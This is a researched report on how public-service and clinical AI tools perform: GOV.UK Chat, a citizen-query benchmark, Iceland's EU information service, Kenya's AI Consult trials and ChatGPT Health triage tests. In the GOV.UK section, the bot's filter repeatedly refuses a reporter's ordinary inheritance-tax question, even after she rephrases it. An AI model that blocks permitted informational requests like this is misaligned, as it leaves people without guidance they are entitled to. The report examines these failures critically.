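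A great deal depends on whether users check the answers. The "Human review" section of the transparency record describes users being encouraged to read the linked pages. No official reviews an answer before it reaches the user, so the user has to review it despite knowing the least about the rules. Some people can't easily check the links. Computer Weekly's *Gov.uk chatbot makes government services faster to access* reports a known fault that prevents Android users who navigate with an external keyboard from selecting individual links in the bot's answers.

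### When the bot doesn't answer

GDS holds that when guidance is thin or a question is out of scope, the bot should admit the limit or give no answer rather than mislead. When the guidance covers only part of a question, the bot gives a partial answer and points to the most relevant pages. According to Which?, the government has also left out translation because it can't yet guarantee that translated answers would be accurate. This avoids one source of error, but people who read little English can't get answers from the bot in their own language.

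This caution also kept the Which? writer from getting an answer when she asked how to reduce the inheritance tax on her estate. The bot replied that it couldn't give advice or couldn't answer. On the third attempt, it said that the response didn't meet its content guidelines and advised her to rephrase the question, which suggests that the final check had blocked a drafted answer. When she asked instead how to reduce the value of her estate for inheritance tax purposes, the bot still didn't answer.

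The bot refused a general question about inheritance tax that sounded like a request for advice. But when a pensioner asked about the heating payment in what sounded like a request for information, it gave a verdict on that person's own case. The contrast is awkward for GDS because it suggests that a filter for the language of advice can still let through answers that people will use as advice.

Clarifying questions are a promising remedy. During the web pilot, some users got no answer because the bot couldn't interpret their wording with confidence, so GDS enabled it to ask what they meant. But the pensioner's question was already clear. To answer it properly, the bot would have had to recognise that the rule depends on total income, as well as understanding the question, and ask whether the pensioner had any income besides the pension.

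Some people in the pilots wanted to speak to an adviser who could see their personal information, but the bot can't connect them to one. According to the tool's privacy notice, *GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2025), it also has no access to personal records, departments' online services, such as Universal Credit accounts, or official sites outside GOV.UK. It can explain how to apply for a benefit but can't tell someone why their application is late.

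The comments under *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025), a Government Digital Service (GDS) blog post about the bot's future, show demand for help with individual cases. Members of the public asked for help with a tax return, a visa refund, a lost phone number and a failed identity check, and staff replied with links to the right contact pages. Helplines remain open, and GDS is working on passing users to departmental staff within the same interface. Until it does, anyone the bot can't help has to find the right office and explain the problem again. Users can also send feedback from a menu beside the text box, which may help GDS improve later answers but doesn't connect them with someone who can settle their case.

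### How general chatbots compare

Many people will put the same questions to a general chatbot. The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, tested the models behind such chatbots on *CitizenQuery-UK*, a set of 22,066 questions and answers about British public services. A language model generated the set from 2,781 GOV.UK pages, imitating the style of questions on public forums such as Reddit (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026, *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*). The published scores cover 11 models, most of them tested on 7,355 of the questions and the ChatGPT models on 500.

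To score an answer, the researchers' software splits it into single claims, and another language model checks each claim against the reference answer. Precision is the share of the claims that the reference supports. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the reference, up to a maximum of 1. The score, called F1@K, combines the two:

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

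If the reference has 10 facts and the model makes 12 claims, of which 9 are supported, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.9 and the score is about 0.82.

When the models received no example answers, their average scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.87, but these averages include a long tail of bad answers. ChatGPT 5.2 had a median of 0.96 but a mean of 0.81, so at least half its answers were excellent and some were very poor. The Open Data Institute gives examples from other models. Llama 3.1 8B claimed that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order. Qwen3-32B wrongly told a pregnant woman that the Sure Start Maternity Grant was available in Scotland. Qwen3-32B, which wasn't limited to official pages, also made the same kind of mistake as the heating payment answer when it gave a small charity a tax deadline without asking for the charity's legal form, which determines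 the return it must file.

The general models declined to answer between 0% and 1.4% of questions, whereas GOV.UK Chat leaves about 12% of in-scope questions unanswered. The general models also wrote at length, adding between five and 17 claims on average beyond those in the reference. When given three sample answers, six of the 11 models wrote less, and five of those six scored lower. The Open Data Institute takes this as a sign that asking for brevity makes models less accurate. But the drops were small, and the score combines correctness with completeness, so a shorter answer can score lower just by leaving out facts.

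These scores aren't comparable with GOV.UK Chat's 90%, because 0.87 is an average score across answers, while 90% is the share of answers that passed a strict test. The benchmark also didn't give the models a search tool, which many people's chatbots now have, and its reference answers go out of date as GOV.UK changes.

The scores may also be too high. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored highest, at 0.87, although its answers averaged about 17 more claims than the reference. An answer can score 0.87 only if at least 77% of its claims count as supported, so an answer with 27 claims would need 21 supported by a 10-fact reference. Either the model repeated itself a lot, which Majithia and colleagues observed, or the small judging model counted too many claims as supported. In their check of 100 outputs, the judging model mostly agreed with human judges.

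GDS says its bot is more accurate on government questions than popular consumer assistants, but it hasn't published the comparison. There is good reason to expect an advantage, though. Rees describes in *UK tax authority plans digital ambassadors to counter AI misinformation* how search engines and AI summaries gave businesses wrong deadlines for value-added tax in 2026. HMRC traced the error to one website, from which it spread to other sites and then to AI systems. A bot that reads only GOV.UK can't pick up errors from other websites, but it will repeat any mistakes on GOV.UK.

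### From answering to acting

GDS wants the bot to carry out tasks as well as explain them. It is exploring letting users complete simple transactions in the chat, an idea inspired by Ukraine's Diia.AI, and using the bot inside departments' own services. The UK government's *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home* sets out a plan for AI agents, systems that act with little supervision, to fill in forms, complete applications and book appointments as soon as 2027. Anthropic is building a GOV.UK assistant that will first help people find work, and promises that it will give "tailored advice", which GOV.UK Chat has to refuse. According to Engadget's *There's now an official US government AI chatbot*, the US government plans to let users of its new America.gov chatbot enrol in Medicare, the public health insurance programme, and apply for passports from next year.

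Testing an agent takes more than checking its answers. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) use research on public administration to set out what a useful test should include. It should cover whole processes in which later steps depend on earlier ones, use realistic tasks in realistic proportions, and draw on work that public bodies do or that has to meet the same legal demands. It should also report what the system costs to run and whether it treats different groups fairly. With a language model's help, they examined 1,304 papers on tests for agents and found none that met all the criteria. The biggest gaps were in public-sector tasks and in measures of cost and fairness.

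The emphasis on whole processes matters because errors accumulate. An agent applying for childcare support might have to choose the right scheme, establish the parents' incomes, fill in the form, attach the evidence and submit it. If it gets each of these five steps right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, it completes only 59% of applications without a mistake. Checks between steps could raise that figure, and a test of the whole process would show by how much.

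For GOV.UK, such a test should include parents just below and just above £100,000, people whose income changes halfway through the year, and people who write in non-standard English, since New York's auditors found that small changes in wording could alter the bot's replies. Assessors should count how often the agent finishes, asks for a missing fact or passes the case to an official. They would also need to check whether a parent can spot a wrong entry before the agent submits the form, and whether anyone can reverse it afterwards. The government has said it will examine how to report near misses involving autonomous agents, according to Qazinform's *UK government raises concerns over autonomous AI agents*, and an application that a parent corrects just before the agent submits it would be worth reporting.

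GOV.UK Chat has no appeal route because, according to its transparency record, it neither makes decisions nor assists with them. That reasoning is already debatable when the chatbot's answer to a pensioner is that they have nothing to repay. It would be very hard to defend for an agent that completes a parent's application, because the department will decide the claim based on what the agent entered.

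## Iceland's EU information service: approved sources or the open web

GOV.UK Chat can rely on a large body of official pages that government departments keep up to date. A public service without one may have to choose between a smaller set of approved documents and the open web. Researchers at the University of Iceland compared the two for Evrópuvefurinn, a website that answers questions in Icelandic about the European Union (EU). The university runs the site with editorial independence, and Iceland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs funds it. The site opened in 2011, during Iceland's last attempt to join the EU, and went largely dormant after the government suspended accession talks in 2013.

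The university began reviving the site in 2026, ahead of a referendum on 29 August on whether to resume the talks. *Nei eða já?* (Þórisdóttir, 2026) reports that a private website that used AI to answer questions about the referendum had received about 10,000 questions by late May. The official referendum website took a more traditional approach, and Ísland.is, the government's online portal, credits all of the website's text to the university's Law Institute.

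### Two answers to each question

In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) describe a test they ran before the relaunch. They had no questions from real users, so a language model wrote 287, based on material from a fact-checking project that tracked the referendum debate. The questions covered subjects such as Norway's relationship with the EU, common misconceptions and the referendum itself.

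The system answered every question twice, using Google's Gemini models. One answer drew on a fixed set of about 670 articles that experts had written for the site between 2011 and 2013 and editors had approved. For the other, the model searched the open web, with instructions to prefer reputable and primary sources over blogs, opinion columns and partisan sites.

Five reviewers made 551 evaluations of 449 answers. The reviewers, described in the paper as domain experts, were social science students with a background in European affairs, four of them postgraduates. They marked each answer on seven yes-or-no criteria, such as whether it addressed the question, was accurate and read well in Icelandic. They could separately flag as unfit any source the answer cited.

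The flags let the researchers measure source trustworthiness (whether readers should rely on a source) separately from accuracy. One reviewer thought everything in an article on an unfamiliar news site seemed correct, but flagged the site because a more reliable Evrópuvefurinn article gave similar information. Another objected to a page as evidence for facts but accepted it as evidence of what people were arguing. Readers can't check every claim in an answer, so they need sources that give them good reason to believe the claims they don't check.

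### More answers or better sources

Reviewers flagged at least one source in 65 of the 187 web answers they examined, or 35%. They made 110 flags in total, marking 87 sources as untrustworthy and 23 as irrelevant. The answers cited about six sources each, so reviewers flagged roughly 10% of citations. In their comments, they objected most often to partisan outlets, opinion pieces and second-hand reports of documents that the model could have cited directly.

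Only 16 of the 262 reviewed answers from the curated corpus (6%) had a flagged source. But reviewers could flag those articles only for being out of date, since editors had already approved them. They could not flag a 2012 article for bias, for example, so the gap between 35% and 6% doesn't measure how much more trustworthy the corpus was. The 35% is also uncertain, because it rests mostly on single reviewers' judgments. Two reviewers independently flagged a source in the same answer only six times.

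The model answered questions much more often when it used the open web. When it relied on the articles and they didn't cover a question, it usually replied that it lacked the information.

| Share of evaluations in which the answer... | Corpus, all | Web, all | Corpus, if it addressed the question | Web, if it addressed the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| addressed the question | 48.5% | 91.5% | – | – |
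| was factually accurate | 71.0% | 80.7% | 89% | 85% |
| read well in Icelandic | 85.4% | 78.9% | 92% | 81% |
| was publishable with minor edits | 52.4% | 67.3% | 87% | 72% |

Among answers that addressed the question, those from the corpus were more often publishable. The difference in accuracy was small and could be due to chance. This comparison is biased towards the corpus if the questions it covers are easier than the rest.

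Combined, the figures mean that about 42 in every 100 corpus answers evaluated both addressed the question and were publishable with minor edits, compared with about 66 in every 100 web answers. By the reviewers' overall standard, the web produced more usable answers despite its weaker sources. For a public service, the choice depends on how much worse a badly sourced answer is than "I don't know". Before a referendum, it may be a good deal worse, because the service implicitly endorses whatever it cites.

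### Why good prose says little about the sources

Einarsson and colleagues also compared the web answers that had a flagged source with those that had none. Reviewers found that 90% of the flagged answers addressed the question, against 93% of the others. They judged that 73% of the flagged answers read well, against 83% of the others, and that 84% were free of hallucinations, against 92%. None of these differences was statistically significant. The flagged answers scored lower on all three measures, so a larger study might find a weak link, but a reader who took good prose as a sign of good sources would still have trusted most of them.

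A language model rewrites whatever it retrieves in its own uniform style. Someone who visits a blog can see the author's name, the layout and perhaps a label marking the piece as opinion. One reviewer took an article's odd formatting as a sign that it was unreliable, but a model's answer based on that article wouldn't show that formatting.

An answer that faithfully repeats a partisan claim is fully grounded in its source, so checking groundedness doesn't show whether the source is credible. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) therefore scores credibility and groundedness separately. Facebook was among the ten most cited sources for most of the four assistants the paper covers.

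The reviewers' overall verdicts partly reflected the problem. They judged 47% of the answers with flagged sources publishable with minor edits, compared with 81% of the rest. But they had inspected the sources in the same sitting, so someone reading only the text might not have noticed anything wrong.

### Asking the model and restricting the search

The web answers cited weak sources even though the model's instructions told it to avoid them. To test the effect of these instructions, the researchers ran the 287 questions twice more, with and without the section on choosing sources. That section listed trusted website domains, including those of EU institutions, the Icelandic government and statistical agencies. Listed domains accounted for 21% of citations with the section and 12% without it.

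The experiment measured how closely the model followed the list of approved sources, and the list itself was debatable. It left out RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source, so citing RÚV's reporting counted as noncompliance. It included trade associations and European Movement Ireland, although the same instructions barred the model from relying on advocacy groups for facts. One reviewer flagged an article as not neutral because the European Movement had published it.

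If approved sources are only listed in the instructions, the model still chooses the search terms, receives whatever pages the search returns and may use an unlisted page that fits the question. If the search tool is restricted to approved domains, the software discards results from other domains before they reach the model. Anthropic's *Web search tool* documents a setting that does this. According to Posit, a company that makes software for working with several providers' models, OpenAI's search tool also accepts a list of allowed domains, while Google's accepts only a list of domains to block. A block list can exclude only the propaganda sites that staff at the service already know about.

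Even a strict list of domains can't separate reliable from unreliable pages on the same site. Vísir, a large Icelandic news site, publishes opinion pieces by members of the public in a separate section, and every flag for untrustworthiness on Vísir concerned one of those pieces. Blocking the domain to exclude them would also exclude the newsroom's reporting.

The system had never cited RÚV in the 287 web answers prepared for review, but in the experiment it cited RÚV 50 times with the list of trusted domains and 50 times without it. The model, questions and search tool were the same. The runs took place a few days apart, and in the experiment the software required the model to return its citations as a structured list, where it had previously extracted them from the written answer. These small changes altered the mix of sources more than the list of trusted domains did, so a deployer needs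 to test the exact set-up the public will use. The results are for Gemini in Icelandic, a language with few good online sources, and may not carry over to another model or language.

### Keeping an approved collection current

Nobody had updated the curated articles since 2013, so they couldn't cover the 2026 debate, but their age explains only part of the gaps. Reviewers judged that 55% of the corpus answers about historical context missed the question, compared with 31% of those about the referendum itself, though there were only 12 referendum questions. Some of that history happened after 2013, but the collection was probably also too narrow.

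Adding new articles isn't enough to keep answers current, as ChatEurope shows. Fifteen partners led by the news agency AFP launched this EU-funded chatbot in 2025, and it answers only from their journalism. The Decoder's *EU-funded ChatEurope news chatbot delivers outdated and incorrect answers* reports that when asked what was going on in Germany, the bot discussed the protection of wolves. Asked about threats to Europe, it cited sources from 2018 on air pollution and didn't mention Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Deutsche Welle, one of the partners, concedes in *ChatEurope* that the bot under-delivered at first, but says it has since improved a lot.

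In December 2026 the project published lessons from its first 16 months and almost 89,700 messages. ChatEurope (2026) concludes that the method works if the articles cover the question, which requires a large, constantly updated collection. Answers to questions that don't specify a period are still more likely to draw on articles from the wrong one, but the project gives no error rate.

News is harder to keep current than official guidance. When guidance changes, the new page replaces the old one, but a news archive keeps both old and new articles, and a 2018 report is still a good account of 2018. Approving each article once doesn't show which ones are current, so someone also has to date the articles, mark those that later events have made outdated, and make the search use the dates and marks.

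ChatEurope's experience also suggests that the Icelandic test questions were easier than real ones. Many ChatEurope users ask short or unclear questions, or want to know how a rule applies to them after moving to another country. The Icelandic researchers, by contrast, used a second model to check that each question made sense by itself.

### Who chooses the sources?

Restricting the sources protects against manipulation of the web. In DV's *Þórunn Sveinbjarnardóttir* (2026), the speaker of Iceland's parliament warns that people abroad are writing web content to steer AI. Einarsson and colleagues cite an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, in which leading chatbots repeated claims from a Kremlin-linked network in a third of the responses tested. They also cite later research that mostly attributes this to a shortage of good sources on niche questions. Icelandic has about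 370,000 speakers, so such shortages are likely to be common.

They object that an approved list concentrates editorial power in whoever maintains it. Here the state was paying for the service, and the government had proposed the referendum. *Iceland government respects EU referendum ‘No’ vote, prime minister says* (Simsek, 2026) reports that 52.8% of voters rejected new talks. If the service had excluded outlets that many of those voters read, they would have had some reason to suspect the motives behind it.

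The flags show how hard that suspicion would be to dispel. Reviewers flagged Útvarp Saga, a broadcaster that openly opposes EU membership, more often than any other news outlet. The public seems to share their doubts, as only 15% of respondents in a national survey rated it politically independent. Heimildin, whose readers lean left and internationalist, got no flags on 29 references. Either the reviewers were recognising better journalism or their own views on Europe influenced them. The business paper Viðskiptablaðið also got no flags, though its readers lean as far right as Útvarp Saga's audience, so the reviewers weren't simply flagging outlets with right-wing audiences. But its readers also lean internationalist, so this doesn't rule out a bias about the EU. A better test would be to have supporters and opponents of membership judge the same pages.

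The researchers prefer to measure and disclose how trustworthy the sources are and leave the choice of remedy to public debate. The service could show readers where each claim comes from and what kind of source it is. An independent body could also label sources, or readers could choose which ones the search may use. Nobody has tested these ideas on the service's users. Letting readers choose avoids giving an official the power to exclude an outlet, but a committed voter could easily pick only sources from one side. The researchers also propose having a second model check every cited page against published criteria, and scoring each answer for balance, because an answer can present only one side even when all its sources are sound.

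A simpler proposal is to add Evrópuvefurinn's articles to the list of trusted sources for web answers. The researchers had left them out so that the test would measure everything else. Their experiment suggests that naming the site in the instructions would achieve little. Retrieving the relevant articles and giving them to the model with the search results would be more reliable.

Evrópuvefurinn could also have people check answers before publishing them. During the test, reviewers edited 103 answers and marked them ready for publication. The project paid 1,500 krónur, about €10.45, for each reviewed answer. At that rate, reviewing one answer to each of the 10,000 questions the private referendum site had received by May would cost about €104,500. Human review is too slow for a live chatbot, but a website can publish a reviewed answer once for everyone who has the same question.

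## AI Consult: a model that checks clinicians in Kenya

At Penda Health, a network of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, a model checks clinicians' decisions. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and can diagnose and prescribe without a doctor. In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, clinical officer Vyonne Njeri describes seeing a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold, but a yellow box appeared on her screen with advice to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a whoosh through her stethoscope, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital heart defect.

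The yellow box came from AI Consult, which uses a language model to look for mistakes in the clinician's notes during the visit.

### From a button to a traffic light

In the first version of AI Consult, introduced in February 2024, clinicians pressed a button to ask for advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians did so in 47% of consultations between July and September 2024. A panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 of these visits and judged nearly all the advice consistent with local guidelines. But in 62% of the visits, the clinician changed nothing in response.

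The second version, introduced in January 2025, runs automatically, and patients never see it. Whenever the clinician finishes a field in the electronic record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, and moves to another, the software sends the notes so far, without the patient's identifying details, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model's instructions include a summary of clinical guidelines and examples of what deserves each colour of alert. A green tick means the model found no concerns. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. A red alert marks a safety-critical problem and opens a window that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing. The clinician can then change the decision or leave it as it is.

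*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that timing mattered a great deal. Penda first considered running the check when a patient left the room for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and was uncomfortable retracting it. An early version also had no green tick, so clinicians waited in case a warning was coming. Another version gave red alerts for so many gaps in patients' histories that Penda relaxed the threshold, fearing that clinicians would stop reading the alerts.

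### Fewer errors in the records

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits with and without it. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits. In the main study period, which began in March, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

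These are relative reductions. Korom and colleagues also calculate that the tool prevented one diagnostic error for about every 18 visits and one treatment error for about every 14. These figures imply that the raters found diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it, and treatment errors in about 57% and 49%, so most of the errors remained. The raters also disagreed considerably about what counted as an error, with a kappa of only 0.22 for treatment errors when two of them rated the same visit. They didn't know which clinicians had the tool, so their disagreement shouldn't have favoured either group, but it makes the absolute rates uncertain. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

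The tool achieved little at first. The reduction in treatment errors was only 4% in the first month, which could have been chance. In the first weeks, between 35% and 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, whether or not the clinician could see the alerts. The tool ran silently for clinicians who couldn't see them, so the researchers knew which alerts they would have received. Penda then appointed respected colleagues at each clinic to promote the tool, coached clinicians individually, and told each how often they left red alerts unresolved and how they ranked against their peers. The unresolved share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest. Coaching may not explain all of the improvement, since Penda also fixed slow and unreliable alerts during the first month.

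Ranking clinicians this way can reward longer notes, because a clinician can sometimes clear a red alert by writing more rather than by changing the treatment. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, and the raters saw only the records, so part of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. Clinicians with the tool also spent longer on each patient, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

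### Two deaths

Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, two of which concerned deaths. One patient was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The clinician didn't have access to the tool, so couldn't see the several red alerts it produced in the background, which recommended a closer examination of the heart and lungs. The other patient was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. That clinician had the tool, which produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing.

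Korom and colleagues judged both deaths potentially preventable with correct use of AI Consult, although nobody can know whether acting on the alerts would have saved either patient. They also can't tell whether the infant's clinician saw the alerts, which is the most important fact for working out what went wrong. The log kept the model's advice, but the infant died in the first weeks, when red alerts didn't always appear and the system didn't yet record whether anyone had acknowledged them.

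The reviewers found no reports in which the tool's advice had caused harm. In three reports, the tool had failed to suggest a safer alternative, for example when a clinician prescribed a drug that is unsafe in the first three months of pregnancy.

### The randomised trial

In follow-up calls, 3.8% of the patients whose clinicians had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could have been due to chance, and only about 40% of patients answered. The study therefore left open whether fewer errors in the records meant healthier patients.

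Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between 22 April and 16 July 2025. The model was again GPT-4o. The paper says it was the May 2025 release, although enrolment began in April. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool, but had no role in the trial.

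Research assistants phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Treatment failure meant that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Kenyan family physicians decided which cases counted as failures, without knowing whether the clinician had used the tool. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients whose clinicians had the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 whose clinicians did not (2.0%).

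The trial's main result appears to contradict the raw counts. In the raw counts, the odds of treatment failure (the number of patients whose treatment failed divided by the number whose treatment didn't) were about 8% higher with the tool, an odds ratio of 1.08. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinical officers, the odds were 23% lower with the tool, an odds ratio of 0.77.

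Both figures can be correct, as a hypothetical example with two clinics shows:

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, with sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B, with healthier patients | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 98 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) |

The tool does better in each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients are at the clinic where failure is more common. Adjusting for clinic corrects this by comparing patients within the same clinic.

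Something similar probably happened in the trial, where the split between the groups varied widely by clinic. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. The adjusted estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this agreement is weaker evidence because the statistical method pulls the clinics' estimates towards one another.

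The adjusted figure doesn't establish a benefit either. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the results are compatible with anything from 45% lower odds of treatment failure to 8% higher. NPR reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, but the 23% refers to the adjusted odds. The number of failures was slightly higher with the tool.

### Better plans, similar outcomes

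The family physicians also reviewed 2,000 records from the trial. The odds of a better rating were about 70% higher with the tool, for both the diagnosis and the treatment plan. There are several reasons why this might not show up in patients' health within 14 days.

It is hard to show that the tool improves patients' outcomes, mainly because most patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's investigators, makes this point in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The earlier study's raters found treatment errors in about half of all visits, but treatment failed for only about 2% of patients in the trial. If treatment errors caused every one of those failures and the tool prevented 13% of them, the failure rate would fall from 2.0% to about 1.7%. Agweyu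 and colleagues had planned a trial large enough to detect a fall from 2% to 1%. Bilal Mateen, another investigator, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

Some benefits also take longer than two weeks to appear. Treating high blood pressure prevents strokes years later, and a patient whose clinician misses the condition may feel well on day 14.

Patients' behaviour can also be a misleading measure. In the 2025 study, 12.3% of patients who received only appropriate medicines later sought care outside Penda, compared with 7.9% of those who received inappropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were judging whether they got the medicine they felt they needed. If a clinician follows a correct alert and withholds an antibiotic, the patient may therefore seek care elsewhere.

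A less favourable explanation is that the written plans improved more than the care patients received. The software let clinicians copy the model's suggestions into the notes, which could raise the ratings without changing treatment. The researchers found no clear improvement in the particular treatments they examined. For example, clinicians handled antibiotics correctly for 42% of feverish patients with the tool and 46% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Still, the model cost only about four US cents per patient, so it could be worth using even if it prevented few failures.

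### A thousand red alerts

The trial's physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts, along with the model's advice and the clinicians' responses. They rated 918 pieces of advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 neutral, and 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The physicians considered the clinician's decision about the advice unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

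In these 716 unjustified decisions, clinicians usually seem to have acted on part of a sound warning and left out the rest. Clinicians rejected the advice entirely in only 232 cases, so they followed some of it in at least 484 of the unjustified decisions. Only 82 pieces of advice weren't rated safe and appropriate, so at least 634 of the unjustified decisions concerned advice that was.

This is the most serious objection to using models only as assistants. The human's final say is supposed to protect patients, but here it let clinicians discard good advice about problems the model had flagged as critical. Ezekiel Emanuel and his co-authors predicted in their JAMA essay that people would worsen the decisions of a model that outperformed them. Unlike most of the evidence they had, these figures come from live care.

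The physicians saw only the record, while the clinician saw the patient and may have known that a drug was out of stock or that the patient couldn't pay for a test. Clinicians in the 2025 study complained that the tool gave red alerts for injections even when they had recorded that the patient was vomiting everything. Reasons like these surely explain some of the 716 decisions, but are unlikely to explain most of them. Asking clinicians for a short reason when they override a red alert would help show how many such cases there are.

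Giving clinicians the final say also blocks some harmful advice. In the 2024 review of the first version, Agweyu and colleagues found 115 harmful recommendations in 1,469 visits. Clinicians kept 48 of them out of the final notes but adopted the other 67 at least in part. A system that carried out its own advice would have acted on all 115. Whether that is worse than losing good advice depends on how much harm each does, which these counts don't measure.

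Penda's experience in 2025 also suggests that institutions can get clinicians to act on much of the good advice they would otherwise ignore, while leaving the decision to them. Coaching and more reliable alerts halved the share of visits with an unresolved red alert, whereas the trial added no incentives to use the tool. But the ranking counts every unresolved alert against the clinician, so it penalizes rightly overruling the model as well as ignoring it.

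Finally, nobody has shown that following the alerts would have made patients healthier. The trial had no group in which the model's advice took effect automatically, and such a group would still have needed clinicians. The model could flag a high heart rate, but Njeri had to listen to the baby's chest. In three of the 12 safety reports, the model couldn't help because the clinician hadn't entered the necessary details or the patient had left early.

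A second clinician could settle disagreements over red alerts, much like the tiebreaker in *Beyond AI advice*. Penda records more than 1,000 visits a day, so if 20% ended with an unresolved alert, at least 200 cases a day would need a second opinion, or more than 12 per clinic. Penda would probably have to reserve the procedure for the most dangerous alerts. Patients in the trial knew from the consent process that an AI tool would assist clinicians, but they couldn't ask for a second opinion because of a dismissed warning, since they had no way of knowing about it.

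### When the model advises the patient directly

With ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched on 7 January 2026, the patient reads the model's advice and no clinician has to be involved. This can help people who can't get to a clinic, but the patient is then the only person who can catch a mistake.

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health's advice on how urgently someone needs care. They ran the test between 9 and 11 January, when the service used a version of gpt-5-mini. They wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as test results. They also varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms, which produced 960 responses in total. Three physicians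 had set the correct level of urgency for each case, from staying at home to going to the emergency department immediately.

ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 52% of the emergencies, each time advising them to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It also recommended too much care in 65% of the cases that patients could safely have monitored at home. In borderline cases, a comment from a friend or relative made the advice more likely to change.

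The 52% is 33 errors in 64 responses to two scenarios. An asthma attack that had only partly responded to an inhaler accounted for 28 of the errors, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, accounted for the other five. In a separate set of 128 responses about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta, ChatGPT Health made no such errors. Across both sets, 17% of its responses under-triaged the emergency. The researchers chose the cases, so neither percentage is an estimate of how often it would fail in real emergencies.

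OpenAI told Pulse, a magazine for British family doctors, that the study didn't reflect how people typically use the service and that the company continually updates the model. The test did require the model to choose one of four letters, even if it would normally have asked a question first. To see how much this mattered, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues gave the basic versions of the same cases to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not to ChatGPT Health itself (*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, 2026).

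| Format for the four emergency cases | Under-triage |
|---|---|
| Original prompt, answer as a letter | 17% |
| Patient's own style, answer as a letter | 21% |
| Patient's own style, answer in free text | 50% |

This supports OpenAI's objection only in part. The format changes the result, but the free-text answers, which are closest to ordinary use, scored worst. Fraile Navarro and colleagues explain that the models usually told patients to be seen the same day, and often to go straight to the emergency department if, for example, their blood sugar was high. The scoring scale had no level for this advice, so it counted as care within 24 to 48 hours. The physician who checked a sample of the answers also doubted that the asthma patient needed the emergency department. But the models gave a new answer in each format, so some of the difference may come from the advice itself.

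Newer models still under-triage. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which tested models on questions about breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4 of 50 high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. A fairer test of a patient-facing system would let it ask questions before its advice is scored. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose writing the patient's replies in advance, so that models asking for the same information would get the same answer.

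## Doctors reviewing replies drafted by a model

In many American clinics, a model drafts replies to patients' messages and doctors check them, the reverse of the arrangement at Penda's clinics, where a model checks what clinicians have written. Patients send these messages through a portal, a secure website linked to their medical records, to ask about symptoms, test results, prescriptions or appointments. Olsen (2026) reports in *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds* that the number of messages patients wrote rose by 153% between 2020 and 2025. In Connecticut Public's *Dartmouth study finds AI can help doctors sound more empathetic* (2026), Tim Burdick, a family doctor at Dartmouth Health in New Hampshire, says that roughly 500 messages a week keep doctors like him working until 9:30 p.m.

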